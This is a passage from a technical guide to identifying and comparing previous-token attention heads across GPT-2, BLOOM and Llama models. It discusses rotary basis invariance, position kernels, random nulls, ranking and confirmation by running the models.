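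Gᵀ R_Δ G⁻ᵀ = R_Δ for every Δ.

This holds when G treats each rotary pair separately and only rotates and scales it, so that G has a 2×2 block with rows (a, −b) and (b, a) for each pair and zeros elsewhere. For a head with 64 rotated coordinates, G has 32 such blocks with two free numbers each, so 64 free numbers instead of the 4,096 in an unrestricted G. Tran and colleagues prove that if the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads are the same, the only other change to the query and key weights that works is reordering whole heads.

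Their model rotates every coordinate and has no causal mask, so the proof that no other changes work does not directly cover Pythia or Llama. The permitted changes are still safe in those models because they leave every score unchanged. By the same reasoning, an analyst can freely mix Pythia's unrotated coordinates with one another, but not with the rotated ones.

Li writes that a change of basis leaves M and everything observable unchanged. This is true of GPT-2 and BLOOM, but in rotary models many changes of basis preserve M and alter the scores. A rotary analysis should therefore use quantities that stay the same under every change of basis that preserves the scores. Within a pair, the product of the query and key lengths and the angle between them stay the same, but either length alone can change.

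The proof also relies on the fact that when a token attends to itself, its score is xᵀMx/√d, and the antisymmetric part of M contributes zero. In a fully rotary model, M gives the exact score only in this case, at distance zero, so the antisymmetric part, which the directional fraction measures, has no effect there. Its components still affect scores at other distances, but with weights changed by the rotation. In GPT-2, the antisymmetric part acts unaltered on every pair of different tokens, so a directional fraction of 0.7 does not mean the same thing in GPT-2 and Llama.

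M is still useful for comparing heads within one positional encoding scheme. Tran and colleagues retrained the first attention layer of small models several times, then matched the four heads of one copy with those of another by comparing M and the value-output weights. They ranked all 24 possible matchings by how well the two copies could be blended, with 1 as the best. Their chosen matching had an average rank between 2.2 and 4.7. The method worked about as well for rotary models as for models with absolute positions.

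### Step 3: compute the position kernel by the method its scheme requires

In GPT-2, the kernel is computed from M, the biases and the position vectors. In BLOOM, it is computed from the slope and the average content score, and in Llama, from the average query and key and the rotation between them. After the softmax, each kernel is expressed as shares of attention, so kernels from all three families have the same meaning and units. The kernel also stays the same under any change of basis that preserves the head's function. No statistic of M alone has both properties across the four schemes.

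A simple distance between two kernels is total variation, the share of attention that would have to move to turn one into the other. Gibson used it to check approximate attention patterns. With content set to zero, the two steepest heads of BLOOM-1b1 are 0.12 apart, while the steepest and flattest are 0.97 apart in a very long text. The second distance falls to 0.93 if only the last 128 tokens count, so every family needs to be measured over the same window.

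The kernels must also be of the same kind. Herasimchyk and colleagues used the bare distance penalty for ALiBi models, but for rotary models they averaged over texts and included the effects of the value and output weights. That suits their aim of predicting how much each position influences the output, but a difference between these two kinds of kernel would not show that the heads attend to different places.

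Gibson considers T5 and ALiBi much easier to handle than GPT-2, because the softmax of their bias terms gives a kernel without approximating LayerNorm. Rotary embeddings are harder, because a head's preference between two tokens can change with distance, as in Gibson's example of even and odd positions.

The rotary formula shows how this can happen. Suppose one pair turns by one radian per token, and the keys of two possible tokens, A and B, point a quarter turn apart. For a suitable query, A scores cos Δ and B scores sin Δ.

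| Distance | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.84 | B |
| 6 | 0.96 | −0.28 | A |

Averaging the two columns gives a kernel but hides the reversal. In the first layer of an ALiBi model, the gap between A and B would be the same at every distance.

An analyst can measure how serious the problem is for a particular head by computing scores for a sample of token pairs at several distances, then fitting each score as the sum of a token-pair term and a distance term. The residual is the interaction between content and position. It is exactly zero for different tokens in BLOOM's first layer and should be small in GPT-2's, but the architecture of a rotary model sets no such limit. If the residual is large, the kernel describes the head poorly.

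Researchers should also report the size of the content scores, because these can override the kernel, as they do in head 1 of GPT-2's first layer.

### Position vectors for deeper layers

Beyond the first layer, the position information reaching a head depends on the earlier layers. Jiajun Song and Yiqiao Zhong give a practical way to estimate it in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They run a model on thousands of texts (6,400 in their main measurements) and record the vector at each position in each layer. For each layer, the average over all texts and positions is μ, and the average over texts at position t, minus μ, is the position vector for t. Subtracting μ and the position vector from a recorded vector leaves the part that depends on the text.

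Putting these vectors into the score formula gives four parts: position-position, content-content, and the two mixtures. In the plotted GPT-2 heads, the position-position part accounts for attention to neighbouring tokens, while the content-content part accounts for attention to identical tokens and to tokens that follow an earlier match. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part peaks at the current token for most query positions. This fits the earlier observation that GPT-2's slow helix cannot easily single out the previous token.

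A probe that uses these averages is no longer weight-only, because it requires a forward pass on every text. The added compute is modest, since all the heads in a layer share one set of averages.

| Model | Size of the positional part relative to the whole vector | Typical cosine between position and context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.19 |

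These values were measured on web text after subtracting μ, then averaged over layers. Random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.1, so position and context separate more cleanly in GPT-2 than in the other two. In Llama 2, most of the position information enters later, through the rotation, so its heads may still use position even though the positional part is small.

Applying the method to a rotary model therefore requires inserting the rotation between the query and key in all four parts. It also requires keeping μ, which Song and Zhong set to zero for convenience when they split the score. A rotary previous-token head depends on a component that all tokens share, and that component is part of μ, so discarding μ could remove the preference that the kernel is supposed to measure.

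For all models, it is safer to average the vectors after normalisation, since M acts on those. Song and Zhong also leave out the first token because of the attention sink. But averaging over texts removes information specific to each text, such as which token is at a given position. Some heads may use this information to find the previous token, as L4H11 in GPT-2 seems to do.

### Step 4: compare each statistic with a matched random null

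A raw value is hard to interpret without knowing what a random head would score. Li's null for M keeps the singular values and randomises the directions. Many random draws are feasible because M has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the much smaller matrix W_K W_Qᵀ, which is 64 by 64 for a GPT-2 head instead of 768 by 768.

Li found that using the null instead of raw values hardly changed one partial correlation in GPT-2 (−0.204 versus −0.206). But all heads in GPT-2 are the same size, so the null may still be needed when comparing families that differ in head size and singular values.

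To interpret a kernel, the analyst needs a null that keeps the model's positional scheme. For GPT-2, the analyst randomises the directions in M but keeps the position vectors. The null keeps the slope for BLOOM and the rotation for Llama. In BLOOM-1b1's steepest head, for example, the penalty alone gives the previous token 25% of the attention. A rotary head with no preference among 128 tokens would give it 0.8%, so a figure of 25% there would have to come from the learned weights.

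### Step 5: rank heads within their model

Ranking heads within each model removes differences between families in the overall size of weights and scores, but the choice of what to rank matters more. Li's percentiles of 0.21 for GPT-2 and 0.89 for Pythia-410M are already ranks within a model, and they differ because the rotational fraction depends on the positional encoding scheme. Ranking heads by the share of the kernel at Δ = 1 would at least order them by the same property.

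Ranks can also mislead, because every model has a top five, even a model without any previous-token heads. Five heads are also 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.5% of those in Llama-3-8B. An analysis should give the underlying values next to the ranks and try several cut-offs, as Li did.

### Step 6: confirm the candidates by running the model

The previous-token score is the most direct test for previous-token heads. A broader test is to swap parts of a text and see whether attention stays at the same positions or follows the tokens. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* formalizes this idea with definitions, a theorem and two scores.

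Fix the query and consider the vectors before it. A head acts positionally on that input if the score at each position stays the same however one rearranges the vectors. It acts symbolically if each vector keeps its own score wherever it goes. The exclusion theorem limits how far a head can do both:

variance of the scores ≤ D_pos + D_sym.

D_pos is the average squared change in score when the vector at a position is replaced with a different one, and D_sym is the average squared change when a vector moves to a different position. Both are zero for a head that fits both definitions perfectly, so all its scores must be equal and its attention uniform. To compare the scores at two positions, the proof first replaces the vector at the first position with the one from the second, then moves that vector to the second position. If neither step changes the score much, the two original scores must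 be close.

For real models, the researchers divide the text into blocks and average the attention weight in each. They then swap two blocks and recompute their averages. The positional score uses cosine similarity to compare the new pair of averages with the old pair in the same order, and the symbolic score compares the new pair with the old pair reversed. The researchers give more weight to swaps between blocks whose average attention differs greatly.

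Suppose two blocks have averages of 0.9 and 0.1. If the averages do not change after the exchange, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.22. If the averages swap, the positional score is 0.22 and the symbolic score is 1. If the two averages are equal, both scores are 1.

The main experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-it a list of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. Heads mostly had high positional scores in early layers and high symbolic scores in late layers, and the two scores were negatively correlated. When the researchers examined each rotary frequency separately, low frequencies were associated with symbolic behaviour and moderately high ones with positional behaviour. At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both. The researchers also applied the scores to models from the Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families and reported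 the same link between frequency and behaviour.

To compare heads across schemes, an analyst should compute this measure by rearranging the tokens of the text before the model processes them, as the experiments did. The formal definition instead rearranges the vectors that enter a head. In GPT-2, those vectors already contain position information, and a head's attention scores depend only on them, so under the formal definition every GPT-2 head would count as symbolic, even a perfect previous-token head.

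The published set-up is also unsuitable for previous-token heads. It measures attention only from the last token of the prompt, and the token before that is part of the question, not of an exchanged sentence. A previous-token head would therefore give the sentences almost no attention, and its scores would depend on the little they received. Averaging over blocks also hides fast rotations. Each sentence has roughly six tokens and the fastest pair completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so the pair's peaks and troughs nearly cancel within a block. This may partly explain why the highest frequencies looked uniform, although Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B's previous-token head relies on them.

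Swapping single tokens near the query would fix both problems. It would also allow shorter texts, which are necessary for GPT-2 because 256 sentences of six tokens each exceed its limit of 1,024 tokens.

### Step 7: count models in the statistics

The sample size for a claim about positional schemes is the number of independently trained model families, however many heads each contains. Li's seven models cannot give a p-value below 0.029. Four rotary families and five others, if perfectly separated, would give a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. Head counts remain useful for describing how much heads vary within one model.

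### Three heads worked through

Judged by M alone, L4H11 in GPT-2 small is at the 0.22 percentile for rotational fraction, which is content-like on Li's account. A researcher looking for the rotational profile of Pythia's previous-token heads would reject it.

The adjusted analysis first centres M and adds the query bias, then checks the reconstructed scores. Computing the kernel requires position vectors estimated at layer 4. The kernel may be fairly flat because the head seems to rely on information that depends on the text, so this step could also miss the head. Running the model shows that the head gives almost all of its attention to Δ = 1, which settles its class.

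The weights also provide evidence that does not involve the kernel. For each of three induction heads, L4H11 ranks first among the 60 to 72 earlier heads on the overlap measure that Li applied to L5H2 in Pythia-410M. This supports L4H11's role in the induction circuit, although the overlap does not show that the head attends to the previous token.

**A previous-token head in BLOOM-1b1.** The five strongest such heads have a median percentile of 0.26, so judging by M alone, they again appear to match content. The rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose one head has a slope of 0.25 and sits in a later layer, where it can use information from earlier heads. Its learned content scores, after division by √d, average −2 for the current token, 3.5 for the previous one and 0 for all others.

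| Distance | Fixed penalty | Learned score | Total | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.5% |
| 1 | −0.25 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 90% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 2% |
| 3 or more | −0.75 and below | 0 | −0.75 and below | 7% |

The penalty alone would give the previous token 17% of the attention, so the null for this head is 17%. The learned scores account for the rise to 90%.

L14H26 has the second-highest previous-token score in Llama-3-8B. The five strongest heads have a median percentile of 0.79, so without an adjustment, a reader would call them rotational and might conclude that the rotation in M makes them attend to the previous token. The comparison with the null is evidence against this, because the strongest heads in the rotary models have scores close to those of random matrices.

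For this head, folding requires the RMSNorm gains but no centring. The score check must use Llama 3's own rotary base. Computing the kernel then requires the average query and key at layer 14, with μ kept in. If the head works like the rotary constructions described earlier, the kernel should peak at Δ = 1, and so should each of the strong pairs. The phase ablation tripled the induction loss, which already shows that the head depends on a part of the score that M omits.

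An analyst using M alone would put the GPT-2 and BLOOM heads in one class and the Llama head in another. The adjusted analysis groups all three together by what they attend to, but it does not show whether they find the previous token in the same way.

### What no adjustment removes

Some differences between families affected training, so no calculation on the finished weights can remove them. In Llama 3, several query heads share one set of key weights. Li copies the shared weights to obtain 1,024 separate matrices, but the copies are not independent. If a component of the keys helps one head find the previous token, it is also present for the other heads in the group, which may have to compensate for it. GPT-2's heads don't have this constraint. Treating each group as a unit avoids overstating the sample size, but it cannot show what weights the heads would have learned with separate keys.

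Layers with a limited attention window cause a different problem. Li suggests that GPT-Neo's local-attention layers are one reason its moderate previous-token heads differ from those of GPT-2 and OPT. With a 256-token window, for example, even a head with no positional preference can't attend further back. Applying the window to the kernel reproduces this limit. But the head also trained under the limit, and its weights might have developed differently in a full-attention layer.

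The tokeniser determines what "the previous token" refers to. GPT-2 can split "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", so its previous-token head sometimes links two parts of one word. With a tokeniser that keeps the word whole, looking back one token would reach the previous word. Testing on random tokens removes ordinary word patterns from the measurement, but the head was still trained on text that contains them.

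Training data also differ. BLOOM was trained on dozens of natural languages, and a distance that is useful in one language may be less useful in another or in program code. The texts used for measurement matter too, but an analyst can keep these the same. In Llama 2, Song and Zhong found that the relative size of the positional part was 0.07 on Wikipedia text, 0.14 on web pages and 0.21 on code.

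Depth is the hardest difference to match. Layer 4 is a third of the way through GPT-2 small but an eighth of the way through Llama-3-8B, and matching heads by either layer number or fraction of depth doesn't guarantee that they receive equally processed vectors. Ranking heads within layers helps if both families have previous-token heads at similar depths. If one family has them in its first layer and the other only after several layers, the heads receive different information, which may explain part of the difference in their weights.
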